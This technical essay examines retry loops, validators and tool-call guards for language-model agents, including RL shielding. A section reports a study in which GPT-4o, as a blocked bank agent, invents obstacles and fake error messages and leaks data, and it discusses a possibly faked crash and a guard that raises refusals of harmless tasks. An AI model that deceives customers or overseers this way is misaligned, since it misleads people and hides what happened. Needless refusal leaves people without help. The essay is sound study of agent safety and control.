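So far a reply has either passed or failed. Now let g be the probability that an attempt produces a good reply that passes, and b the probability that it produces a bad reply that passes. The layer rejects the attempt with probability 1 − g − b. To accept a bad reply on attempt k, it must first reject k − 1 replies, so the probability is (1 − g − b)^(k−1) · b. Adding these up for attempts 1 to n gives the probability that the layer ends with a bad reply:

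b · (1 − (1 − g − b)^n) / (g + b)

With g in place of the first b, the same formula gives the probability of ending with a good reply. For g = 0.10 and b = 0.01, the results are:

| Retry budget | Good reply accepted | Bad reply accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0% | 89% |
| 3 | 26.8% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| 5 | 40.1% | 4.0% | 55.8% |
| 10 | 62.6% | 6.3% | 31.2% |
| 20 | 82.1% | 8.2% | 9.7% |
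| no limit | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0% |

Suppose that in every hundred attempts, on average, a validator accepts ten good replies and one bad one. With a budget of twenty attempts per complaint, one complaint in twelve ends in a wrong refund. A larger budget increases good and bad acceptances in the same proportion, so one accepted reply in eleven is bad whatever the budget. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* that a loop with no limit on retries returns a wrong answer with probability b/(g + b), after 1/(g + b) attempts on average, where g and b are the probabilities that a single attempt produces an accepted good reply and an accepted bad reply.

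Retrying therefore turns unresolved complaints into a fixed mixture of right and wrong refunds. Whether that is an improvement depends on the fallback. If the fallback is to pass the complaint to a clerk, allowing twenty attempts instead of one means that, for every hundred complaints, the clerk handles about 79 fewer and about seven more customers get the wrong amount. The shop can change the mixture only by improving the model or the validator. Halving b to 0.005 lowers the error rate with no retry limit from 9.1% to 4.8%.

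### Hard prompts produce the worst acceptances

For a single complaint, the mixture of right and wrong answers stays the same from one attempt to the next. Across many complaints, it gets worse with later attempts, because the complaints that reach a fifth attempt are mostly hard ones, which the model usually gets wrong.

*Odds Law* states the relation using odds. If the validator accepts a correct reply with probability β and an incorrect one with probability α, acceptance multiplies the odds that the reply is correct by β/α. A validator that accepts every correct refund and 2% of the incorrect ones therefore multiplies the odds by 50. On an easy complaint, where the model is right 90% of the time, the odds rise from 9 to 450, and about one accepted refund in 450 is wrong. On a hard complaint, where the model is right 2% of the time, the odds rise from about 0.02 to 1.02, and about half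 of the accepted refunds are wrong.

Suppose 10,000 complaints arrive, of which 9,000 are easy and 1,000 are hard in this sense. The expected numbers are:

| Attempt | Hard complaints among those still open | Replies accepted | Of these, wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8,158 | 38 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 52% | 834 | 21 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 91% | 114 | 18 | 16% |
| 4 | 99% | 43 | 17 | 41% |
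| 5 | almost 100% | 34 | 17 | 48% |

The validator is the same in every row. A team that checked a random sample of accepted refunds would find about one error in a hundred and might conclude that the layer works well on every attempt. Only by sorting the sample by attempt number would the team notice that about half of the refunds accepted on late attempts are wrong. The real refund validator is probably far worse than this one, since it checks only that the amount lies in a range. If it passed half of all wrong amounts, 96% of the accepted refunds on hard complaints would be wrong.

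The table can also help us choose a budget. Suppose a wrong refund costs c times as much as a right one is worth, and falling back costs nothing. Another attempt is then worthwhile only if the replies accepted on that attempt are right with odds better than c to 1. For c = 4, the third attempt is worthwhile, with odds of about 5 to 1, but the fourth is not, with odds of about 1.5 to 1. The budget should therefore be three attempts, even if model calls are free.

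Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on programming problems. They used each problem's original tests as the validator, then used a much larger set of tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct. One accepted program was supposed to pick the positive numbers from a list, but it also rounded them to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

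Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, tried several penalties for a wrong program that passed, and counted an unsolved problem as zero. At a penalty of 4, the best budget was at most five attempts for all four models in that comparison, with computation counted as free. At a high enough penalty, the best budget was zero attempts. As in the table above, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy problems early. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and much gentler for the Code Llama models, and they found no intuitive reason for the difference.

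They also compared weak models given unlimited retries with GPT-4o given a single attempt. For many of the weak models, the share of correct programs among those that passed validation was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no number of retries could make them as accurate as GPT-4o. The models are now more than two years old, but the argument depends only on the two rates, so it applies to any weak model with an imperfect validator.

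Iyengar repeated part of this analysis with 17 models and found that the stronger the model, the more often its wrong programs passed the basic tests, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models still do better overall because they write far fewer wrong programs. But a team that measured its validator's false-acceptance rate with an older model can't assume the same rate for a new one.

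Hopeless prompts are the extreme case because every reply that passes is wrong. If the validator accepts 5% of wrong replies, the chance that it accepts one within sixteen attempts is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. In Bae's replays, which averaged sixteen attempts per problem, a validator with this false-acceptance rate accepted wrong answers to most of the hopeless problems.

Repeating a check doesn't necessarily catch more errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the false-acceptance rate as a property of each case rather than of the validator, so repeated checks tend to miss the same errors. Iyengar's data on language-model judges fit this model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one slightly raised the acceptance of wrong answers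 there, from 50.7% to 53.4%. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. A team therefore has to measure whether repeated checks reduce errors on its own task.

A stricter validator lowers b, but usually g as well, so how strict it should be depends on the budget. Iyengar examined this for an agent that fixes software bugs, with a language model judging each fix. When the agent had only one attempt, filtering through the judge reduced the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and no second attempt could replace them. The best setting was lenient for two attempts and stricter from four onwards. (These figures count a wrong fix and no fix as equally bad. A shop that loses money on wrong refunds would want a stricter check from the start.)

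### Resampling and re-asking

The formulas above describe resampling. Let P be the probability that a reply passes a fixed, deterministic validator, and let p(v) be the probability that the model writes a particular valid reply v. If the layer accepts a reply, that reply is v with probability p(v)/P, however many retries are allowed. Resampling therefore removes invalid replies without changing the relative probabilities of the valid ones.

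Suppose the shop owes 20 dollars to the customer who paid 60. The model writes 80 with probability 0.6, 20 with probability 0.3 and 45 with probability 0.1. The validator rejects 80, so an accepted refund is 20 dollars three times in four and 45 dollars one time in four. As the masked-digits example showed, constrained decoding can distort these proportions.

Re-asking changes the prompt in order to change the distribution of outputs. This can greatly raise the chance of passing, but it can also create new errors. After the message "amount exceeds what was paid", the model may well answer 60, the largest amount that passes, although it would never have written 60 in reply to the original prompt. The values of g and b measured on first attempts are then a poor guide to second attempts, so a team that re-asks has to measure both separately for second attempts.

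Experiments have produced conflicting results on which retry method gets more correct answers. Yuvraj Verma compared the methods on 378 short programming tasks, using three sizes of the Qwen2.5-Coder model and up to eight retries. Some retries only repeated the prompt. Others also showed the model its failed program, along with either the test results or just a notice that it was wrong.

| Model size (parameters) | Solved by resampling | Solved with a bare notice | Solved with test results |
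|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% |

Showing models the test results produced no measurable improvement over the bare notice. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% with resampling. Verma concludes that the old attempt anchors the model, which does less harm in stronger models because their first attempts are closer to correct. About half of the total gain came from the first two retries.

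Whether feedback appears to help depends on the comparison. For the smallest model, retrying with test results solved 12.2 percentage points more tasks than not retrying, but 6.1 points fewer than resampling.

Stronger models seem to make better use of error messages. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared five rounds of repair with five independent samples on models from 2024 and 2025, and found that repair did better relative to independent sampling with more capable models. The two methods used different temperatures, so the error messages may not account for the whole difference.

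Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, tried to find out which part of the feedback helps. In their experiments a language model writes programs for a simulated robot arm. After a failure, the layer adds a short instruction chosen by the type of failure, such as "grasp the object before lifting", and leaves the failed program out of the prompt. On the same 252 initial failures, with up to five retries, the results were:

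| What the retry prompt contained | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| the original task only (resampling) | 68.3% |
| an instruction matched to the failure | 85.3% |
| an instruction taken from a different kind of failure | 86.1% |
| one fixed instruction per task | 86.1% |
| the failed program, the matched instruction and a request to edit | 21.4% |

The instructions helped, but matching them to the failure made no detectable difference. They seem to have worked as general advice about the task, which the programmer could have given at the start. When Aphale and Singh put the fixed instruction and its retry wording into the first prompt, success on the first attempt rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. But on a task where the robot had to grip a nut by its rim, an instruction to grasp objects at the centre cut recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

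The refund layer should therefore state the customer's payment and the 100-dollar limit in the first prompt, so that the model doesn't have to learn them from an error message. These results come mostly from small models writing code, though, and a frontier model correcting a JSON field may behave differently.

### Retries on structured data

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Amit Verma (2026) studied layers much like the refund layer, using nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. In each run, the model identified the entities in a question, gathered facts about them, and wrote an answer. Each of these three steps had its own Pydantic schema, which the prompt included. After a rejection, the layer sent the error message back to the model and allowed up to three more attempts.

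The main results cover 3,997 attempts, of which 1,126 failed validation. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for 878 of those failures. It failed on 66.1% of its attempts, while the other eight models' failure rates ranged from 3.5% to 21.4%. A run with no failures takes three attempts, one per step. With the same layer, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts per run on general-knowledge questions, while Haiku averaged 7.96.

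Retrying nearly always produced a valid reply. Of the 704 runs that failed on the first attempt, 679 produced a valid reply within the budget. Overall, 948 of the 973 runs finished, and 24 of the 25 that didn't were Haiku's.

The most common failure, with 681 cases, was that the model wrapped its JSON in a code fence, the row of backticks that marks code in chat text, although the prompt told it not to. Many libraries remove fences before parsing, but this layer did not. When Verma removed them afterwards, only 48.0% of these replies were valid. Most of the others also contained a text longer than the schema allowed. The error message had not included this problem because the parser stopped at the fence.

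Haiku's results by attempt number show how this affected the retries. Verma reports results for the first two attempts and the 24 final failures. The other numbers can be calculated from the totals of 1,329 attempts and 878 failures.

| Attempt | Replies | Passed | Reason for the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 0 (0%) | all had a code fence |
| 2 | 475 | 240 (51%) | 165 had a code fence, 70 failed for other reasons |
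| 3 | 235 | 91 (39%) | all too long |
| 4 | 144 | 120 (83%) | all too long |

These numbers don't fit the model of independent attempts, even if p varies between prompts. In that model, the pass rate can only stay level or fall from one attempt to the next, because easier prompts tend to pass first and aren't retried. Here it rose from zero to 83%. A team that estimated p from first attempts would have concluded that retrying was pointless.

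Haiku may have run out of attempts because it corrected one problem at a time, as the error messages revealed them. In all 24 steps that used up their attempts, the first and last replies broke the same length limit. In 23 of them, the model received the length error only once before the attempts ran out. Across all models, 354 of the 1,101 retry messages reported only a parsing error when the JSON inside the code fence had another fault.

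Verma therefore recommends removing the fence first and building the retry message from whatever errors remain. The study did not test this advice. It also included no retries without an error message, so its results can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of another attempt.

Some of the limits that triggered retries may not have been worth enforcing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded length limits 18 times, in several cases with notes of 251 to 315 characters where the schema allowed 250. When Verma checked the same replies against a schema with higher limits, all 18 passed. If the consumer can handle 315 characters, raising the limit takes less work than retrying.

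Verma checked only whether replies matched their schemas, not whether their content was correct. The study therefore does not estimate b, and some of the 679 successful retries may have been false acceptances.

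## How do models respond when their outputs keep being rejected?

In Amit Verma's study of structured replies, retrying nearly always worked because a valid reply always existed. In two experiments from 2026, agents often had no acceptable way to do what the customer asked. In one, agents often repeated the same blocked call. In the other, an agent with no permitted way to help began to invent technical faults.

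### A policy that blocks tool calls

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a guard that checks every tool call before the tool runs. They wrote its policies in Lean 4, a programming language that also supports computer-checked mathematical proofs. The agent proposes an ordinary tool call and never writes Lean itself. The guard then collects the facts it needs from the backend database and a journal of earlier events. Text from the agent or a tool doesn't count as a fact, so a written claim that the customer has already approved has no effect.

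A policy consists of permits, which allow a type of action, requirements, which add conditions to it, and forbids, which rule it out. LeanGuard allows a call exactly when

(at least one permit holds) and (every requirement that applies holds) and (no forbid that applies holds) and (no rule produced an error)

In the refund program, a permit could let the agent issue refunds, and a requirement could limit each refund to what the customer paid. Rules can also depend on earlier events. One retail rule lets the agent change an order only after reading the order's status.

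The last condition makes the guard *fail-closed*, meaning that it blocks a call when a check can't reach a verdict. Suppose a rule forbids refunding an order twice, and the refund record is missing. LeanGuard treats the missing record as an error and blocks the call, whereas a program that treated it as no earlier refund would pay. LeanGuard also writes each allowed call into the journal before the tool runs. If the payment service then times out, nobody knows whether the money moved, but the guard can block a second payment because the first call is already in the journal.

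Sankar and colleagues proved that the code evaluating the rules agrees with a separate definition of the policy in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. By their admission theorem, every call the guard allows satisfies this definition. The runtime runs a call only after the guard has allowed it. Lean checks the proofs once, when it builds the policy, so proof checking doesn't delay calls.

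The agent can't cause any change that the policy forbids, as long as the facts that reach the guard match the real state of the backend and every call with consequences passes through the guard. Neither condition depends on the model's behaviour, so the guarantee holds even if the model always makes the worst possible choice.

Both conditions can fail in practice. An agent that can also run shell commands might reach the payment service without going through the guard. In the experiments, a language model stood in for the screen where customers confirm changes, and an audit found faulty confirmations, including one type that lost the customer's payment limit. The theorem also takes the policy as given. A language model helped draft the rules and people corrected them, but a proof cannot detect a rule they forgot.

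### What agents did after a denial

Sankar and colleagues tested the guard on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers. They used five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model attempted each task once without a guard, once with a guard that reported only that the denied call had not run, and once with a guard that gave feedback. The feedback named the broken rule and included a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm the exchange.

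Without a guard, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With the guard, none of the 1,702 calls it stopped took effect. The two kinds of denial compare as follows:

| | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | none | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | none | 620 | 526 |
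| Denied actions later carried out properly | none | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Denials followed by the same call, denied again | none | 30% | 22% |

Agents given feedback repeated themselves less, and they more often met the missing requirement and then succeeded with the same action (p = 0.02). It is less clear whether feedback helped them complete their tasks, since the gain of two percentage points over a bare denial could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Research on MENTOR, a shield for language-model agents, also found that blocked agents repeat their calls.

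Four of the five models solved more tasks with feedback than with bare denials, but the largest solved fewer (71.2% versus 75.9%). Feedback probably didn't cause that drop. In 35 of the 43 tasks that the largest model solved only with bare denials, the run with feedback contained no denials, so the model received no feedback. The models sampled their replies and each task ran only once per setting, so the runs could differ by chance. All five models are small by current standards.

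A recovery rate of 9.1% looks poor, but many of the denied actions should never have gone ahead. Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,613 policy denials by what would have fixed them:

| What the agent needed to do | Denials |
|---|---|
| use a tool from its own interface | 534 |
| take an earlier step first, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| change the values in the call | 252 |
| nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
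| get the customer's approval | 185 |
| nothing, because the policy rules the action out | 153 |

In 344 cases, about one in five, no version of the call was right, so a retry could only waste an attempt or get a wrong action past the guard.

For the 252 calls with wrong values, Lean can search for a correction without calling the model again. It tries up to 32 edits from a prepared list and returns the first that it can prove the policy allows. The search found one for 88 of the 252 calls, in a median time of two milliseconds. Most of these edits redirected a refund to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran the search afterwards on recorded denials, so no agent has yet received such a correction during a task.

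In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later found the same correction by itself, and 16 of those 22 tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests that the corrections are often useful, although the agents that recovered may have had easier tasks.

The proof shows only that the policy allows an edit. The programmer writes a separate condition to check whether the edit still does what the customer wanted. For instance, if the shop owed 20 dollars, accepting an edit that lowered a rejected amount from 80 dollars to 60 would be a false acceptance.

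### The price of a strict policy

On DTap, a benchmark that tests agents with malicious instructions, Sankar and colleagues gave the agents read-only access to records. When the malicious instructions were in the user's own request, the attack success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. The share of harmless tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

Every denial came with feedback, but it couldn't help much because the agents had no way to obtain the missing permissions. Agents failed 1,918 harmless cases that they had solved without the guard. In 992 of these, the guard had blocked the registration of a medical patient, and in another 810, the first action it blocked was a change the agent had no permission or approval to make. On telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, the agents completed 75.3% of harmless tasks with the guard and 75.1% without it, while the success rate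 of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Most of the loss therefore came from withholding permissions that the tasks needed, and a team could avoid much of it by granting them in its policy.

Even under this policy, 289 attacks succeeded. The guard allowed no changes to records in these runs, but the agents wrote harmful text, such as a wrong bill amount or a false statement of company policy. A check on tool calls doesn't examine this text, so a blocked agent can still give the customer false information.

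### An agent with no honest way out

In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo at J.P. Morgan studied what a blocked agent tells the customer. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, play a bank employee who must help customers with their bills. A state machine, a fixed map of permitted steps, blocked the step that would have opened the billing records. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer.

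At first the agent could escape this conflict without lying. It could read out data from its own prompt, admit to being an AI, or send the customer to another department. Rodríguez and colleagues then removed such options one by one:

| Level | What they added | Turns with an invented obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | nothing at first, then a threat of replacement, permission to give plausible explanations, and hints at inventing obstacles | 0 of 360 |
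| 4 | a compliance display with a countdown and alerts for violations | 0 of 60 |
| 5 | removal of all billing data, and detection of any break in character | 8 of 60 |
| 6 | an instruction that the agent doesn't know the bank's policies | 4 of 30 |
| 7 | a ban on taking back earlier statements, with example excuses | 29 of 60 |

At level 5, the prompt mentioned only a customer record that was still loading, but the agent told the customer about an audit restriction and later about a delayed hand-off between the record system and a "billing module". At level 7, the prompt also contained fragments of error messages. The agent completed one as "ERROR 502: Gateway Timeout" and explained it to the customer.

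Even where the table shows zeros, the agent was resolving the conflict by breaking rules. At the four lowest levels it leaked data 62 times and broke character 26 times. These answers were honest but violated the bank's rules. At level 4 the agent also cited "audit restrictions" that weren't in its prompt, which Rodríguez and colleagues treat as a borderline case and leave out of the count.

In eight further sessions of 60 turns each, the agent invented obstacles in six. The first invention came between turns 11 and 32. Level 7 produced 71 such turns and level 5 produced 14, a fivefold difference. (The paper gives a ratio of 3.8, but its averages cover all four sessions at level 7 and only the three sessions with inventions at level 5.)

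Rodríguez and colleagues also tried giving the agent the correct billing data partway through. At level 5, it used the data when they arrived at turn 5, before it had invented anything. At turn 10, after inventing one obstacle, it acknowledged the data but still blamed the system, and at turns 15 and 20 it ignored them. The researchers suspect that earlier inventions make the model stick to its story. However, they ran only one trial per condition, and the conversations were longer when the data arrived later, so length could be the cause. At level 7, the agent ignored the data both times, but its instructions also forbade it to take anything back.

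The study shows that a model can respond to conflicting rules with a false explanation that no check on its actions would catch. We can't use its numbers to estimate how often customer-service agents invent excuses, because they come from one older model and a small number of sessions, and the prompts pushed towards the behaviour. The hints at levels 2 and 3 produced no invented excuses by themselves, but level 5 included them too, so its result doesn't show what the model would do without them. Rodríguez and colleagues also couldn't release their full code and data.

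### The error message that started the study

Rodríguez and colleagues began this work after an earlier test with a similar banking agent. A user tried several times to talk the agent out of its security check, then threatened that "the LLM connection will die". The next three replies were error messages, the first of which contained this text:

`RetryError[<Future at 0x1eaw709cce0 state=finished raised Exception>]`

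When the user offered to continue with the security check, the agent answered normally again. Rodríguez and colleagues concluded that the model had faked a crash, and they say no such exception existed in the system.

The text closely matches what a real retry loop prints when it gives up. Tenacity is a Python library that repeats failed function calls, and according to Tenacity's documentation it normally raises a `RetryError` when a function fails for the last time. A copy of its source code in Google's Fuchsia project builds the message from the name of the error followed by the last attempt in square brackets. A bug report titled *tenacity retry and an "Alert! Unexpected" exception* contains a real example:

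`RetryError[<Future at 0x7fae805f9050 state=finished raised ChunkedEncodingError>]`

A content filter could plausibly have caused a real failure. Rodríguez and colleagues mention that content filters on Microsoft's Azure platform blocked prompts in their experiments as attempted jailbreaks. The user in the original test had just told the agent to forget its instructions and had claimed to be in "admin mode". If a filter rejected every attempt, the retry loop would reach its limit and the program could print its error in place of the reply. The words "Pure Prompt mode error" before the `RetryError` also look like a label that a programmer would add.

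The memory addresses in the transcript, however, are some evidence that the error wasn't real. All three contain a "w", but Python prints addresses in hexadecimal, which uses only the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. A model imitating the format could make that mistake, though someone could also have introduced the letter while copying or anonymising the transcript. The close match doesn't prove that the error was real, because models have probably seen many such messages in public bug reports.

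The transcript alone can't rule out that the program really ran out of retries, but a log of its calls to the model would show whether it did. The later experiments never reproduced a full crash message, and their results don't depend on this one. If the error was real, the program showed a customer its own internal failure as if the agent had written it. A program can prevent this confusion by recording which component produced each message and keeping raw errors out of the chat.

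### Should the layer explain its rejections?

Developers disagree about how much to tell a model about why its output was rejected. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, favour detailed reasons. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to read an agent's planned action and decide whether the agent should proceed, refuse or update the plan. The model chooses "update" when the task is legitimate but the next step is unsafe, for example because a document in the agent's context contains a malicious instruction. The agent then receives a written analysis and plans the step again.

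On a benchmark of such attacks, the guard lowered the average attack success rate across four agents from 74.45% to 10.42%. The share of attacked tasks that the agents still completed rose from 28.45% to 68.60%. After 93.4% of the 1,885 update decisions, the agent needed only one more revision before the guard let it proceed or told it to refuse.

This comparison tests the whole guard, so it doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. Sun and colleagues also ran the same system with the guard model before its special training. That version gave reasons too, but it told agents to refuse far more often. Attacks succeeded only 5.5% of the time, but agents completed just 26.4% of the tasks, so reasons alone evidently weren't enough. The trained guard called for revisions more often, which let agents complete more tasks but also let about twice as many attacks succeed.

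In *KAIJU*, Guerin and Guerin (2026) argue against telling a model why its tool calls were blocked. In their system, the model plans the calls and separate code decides which may run. When the code blocks a call, the model learns only that the step failed, just as it would if the tool were broken. They argue that a model given the reason for each rejection can gradually learn where the policy's boundary lies, and that an attacker who influences the model could exploit this.

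The concern is reasonable, but their experiments measured speed and task completion and did not test it. Withholding reasons may also leave a model unable to tell a forbidden action from a broken tool, so that it keeps looking for another way to do something the policy will never allow. Sankar and colleagues found that agents repeated blocked calls more often after bare denials, which also gave no reason.

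Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that a model under conflicting rules in a validate-and-retry layer may invent content to pass validation, because the error message shows why its output was rejected. They haven't tested this. A mild case would be a model that lowers 80 to 60 after the refund layer's error message.

The best evidence on whether giving reasons for denials leads to more bad actions comes from Sankar and colleagues, who used a language model to judge the completed runs. The judge found violations of the benchmark's written policy in 5.6% of runs with bare denials and 6.5% of runs with feedback, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). But the judge made many mistakes, and the customers in these runs were not trying to discover the rules.

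How much the shop can safely explain about a rejection probably depends on how closely the check matches what it wants. Telling the model that the customer must confirm a refund gives little away, because the guard reads the confirmation from a trusted record and the model can't produce it. A check for suspicious wording is only a rough substitute for detecting fraud, and a model that knows why it was rejected can change the wording without making the claim any more honest. The shop can therefore explain its format rules and refund limits in full, but when it suspects fraud, say only that a person has to review the case.

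### Letting the model report that it can't comply

Whatever explanation a layer gives for a rejection, it should also give the model an acceptable way to report that it can't do the task. In the 344 LeanGuard denials where no call was right, the useful response was to stop and tell the customer. A second output type, like `InvalidRequest` in Pydantic's database example, lets the model give that kind of response.

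The banking study offers some support. GPT-4o invented no obstacles while it had other ways out, even when given hints to do so. Rodríguez and colleagues also tested agents in five divisions of the bank, and report that at level 5 only the compliance officer avoided inventions. Its formal role let it say that it was not authorised to comment, which was both true and in character. However, an appendix to the paper quotes an invented excuse from the compliance officer at level 5, which weakens this evidence. No experiment here compared the same agent with and without such a way out, with everything else the same.

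Systems on both sides of the dispute over giving reasons for rejections already have a way to report that a task can't be completed. Sun and colleagues' guard can tell the agent to stop using tools and explain in plain text why it can't comply. KAIJU can report in its final output that the available tools were insufficient.

In the refund program, the second form of output could be a `cannot_decide` result with a reason from a short fixed list, such as "order record missing" or "customer disputes the limit". A fixed list leaves less room for invented detail than free text. The model could still pick a wrong reason, so the program should check it against the order record where it can. The program can then send the customer a prepared message saying that it couldn't settle the complaint automatically and a clerk will take over. This message is truthful and reveals nothing about the fraud checks.

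A model may also give up on complaints it could have handled. With Sun and colleagues' guard, an agent based on Qwen3-32B refused 17% of harmless tasks on another benchmark, compared with 1% without the guard. The shop should count how often the model returns `cannot_decide` and have a clerk check a sample of those complaints.

Accepting this result doesn't remove the need for a fallback, because under demonic choice the model may never use the option.

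## How does a shield in reinforcement learning work?

When every attempt has failed, a retry layer must find something to return at the last moment. Designers of shields deal with this problem in advance by working out in which situations a safe action will always be available, and the shield keeps the system within those situations.

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* repeatedly observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. It has to try actions to learn which ones bring the most reward over time, so without protection it will eventually try harmful ones.

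In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) put a shield between the agent and its environment, both during training and afterwards. Their running example is a controller for a hot-water tank. Nobody knows beforehand how the cost of heating depends on the water level, so the agent has to learn it. But the engineers know the safety rules and can build the shield from them.

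### From rules to a game

The tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

The first step is to write these rules in *linear temporal logic*, where G means "always" and X means "one step later", which here is one second:

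```
G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

Under the second line, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds. Known algorithms turn such a formula into an *automaton*, a state machine that follows a run step by step and enters an error state at the first violation. The tank's automaton has six ordinary states, which record the valve's setting and how many seconds it has been in that setting.

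The second step is an *abstraction*, a coarse model of what the environment can do. For the tank, it divides the water level into 100 bands of one litre each. While the valve is closed, the level stays in its band or drops by one band. While the valve is open, the level stays in its band or rises by up to two bands. The model contains no probabilities or heating costs. It may include behaviour that never occurs in the real tank, but it must include everything that can occur.

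The third step combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game between two players. The agent chooses the valve setting, and the environment chooses what the water does, within the limits of the abstraction. The agent loses if the run ever breaks a rule. The environment plays as an adversary, so this is another case of demonic choice. The game has 602 states: 6 × 100 combinations of valve history and water level, one state for a broken rule, and one for behaviour that the abstraction rules out.

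### Computing the safe set

Some states break no rule but can no longer avoid breaking one. To find them, we start with W₀, the set of all states that satisfy the rules, and repeatedly remove states that offer no way to stay inside:

Wᵢ₊₁ = all states s in Wᵢ with at least one action whose possible successors all lie in Wᵢ

When a round removes nothing, the remaining states form the *safe set* W, which game theorists call the winning region.

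We can do this by hand for a nearly empty tank. "Level 2" means at least 2 litres but less than 3, and the automaton counts anything below 1 litre as running dry. The states at risk are those in which the valve has just closed and has to stay closed:

| Water level | Closed for 1 second, two more to go | Closed for 2 seconds, one more to go |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | stays | stays |
| 2 | removed in round 2 | stays |
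| 1 | removed in round 1 | removed in round 1 |

Round 1 removes both states at level 1, because opening the valve would break the three-second rule and keeping it closed could let the level fall below 1. The state at level 2 with two seconds to go stays, because the level can't fall below 1 within one second. But the level can fall to 1 with one second to go, and round 1 removed that state, so round 2 removes the state at level 2 as well. Round 3 removes nothing.

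Now suppose the tank is at level 3 and the valve has been open for a while. The shield forbids closing the valve here and allows it only from level 4 upwards. If the agent closed it at level 3, at least 2 litres would remain after one second, but the next state could be level 2 with two seconds to go. That state is outside the safe set because the tank may then run dry whatever the agent does.

The same calculation at the top of the tank rules out opening a closed valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same limits, 4 and 93. In all, the calculation removes only nine states between levels 1 and 98.

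*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Könighofer and colleagues, describes how to find the dangerous states by working backwards. The calculation starts with the states that break a rule, then repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the run into a state already in the set. The time this takes grows linearly with the size of the game.

### Why the shield always has an answer

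Every state in W has at least one action that keeps all possible successor states inside W, which is the most important property of W for a component that must always return something.

The game has finitely many states and each round can only remove states, so eventually some round n removes none and Wₙ₊₁ = Wₙ = W. Any state s in W is therefore also in Wₙ₊₁, which means it has an action whose possible successors all lie in Wₙ, and so in W.

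A run that starts in W and takes only such actions therefore stays in W forever and never breaks a rule. Even if the agent proposes the worst action every time, the shield can look up a safe one to use instead. Alshiekh and colleagues describe this in a longer version of their paper (2017) by saying that the shield "cannot deadlock".

W is also the largest set with this property, which is why mathematicians call it a *greatest fixed point*. Suppose X is any set of rule-abiding states in which every state has an action that stays in X. X lies inside W₀. If X lies inside Wᵢ, each state in X has an action that stays inside Wᵢ, so the next round removes none of them. X therefore lies inside W, and no strategy can guarantee safety from a state outside W.

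The calculation can also leave W empty, which the engineers would learn before they switch the tank on. This would happen if the valve had to keep each setting for a minute, because one opening could add 120 litres to a 100-litre tank. Könighofer and colleagues note that no shield exists when there is no safe action, and that the practical remedy is to relax the requirements.

Könighofer and colleagues explain that a shield that enforces safety can also protect progress indirectly, for instance by keeping a delivery drone from draining its battery before it arrives. Forcing progress directly is harder, because the shield has to decide when to step in, and the agent might have reached the goal by itself a moment later.

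### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can use the safe set before or after the agent chooses an action. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-shield* checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. At level 3 with the valve open, a pre-shield would offer only "open", while a post-shield would change "close" to "open".

Könighofer and colleagues point out that several common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a pre-shield easy to add. A post-shield works with any agent, including one that is already trained, but it can disrupt learning if the agent attributes the result of the shield's replacement action to the action it proposed.

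Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to score an unsafe action that the agent proposed and the shield replaced. The agent can receive a penalty for the proposal, or it can receive the reward that the replacement earned. An agent trained with the penalty may still propose unsafe actions occasionally, and one trained with the replacement's reward has no incentive to stop proposing them, so the shield has to stay in place after training in both cases.

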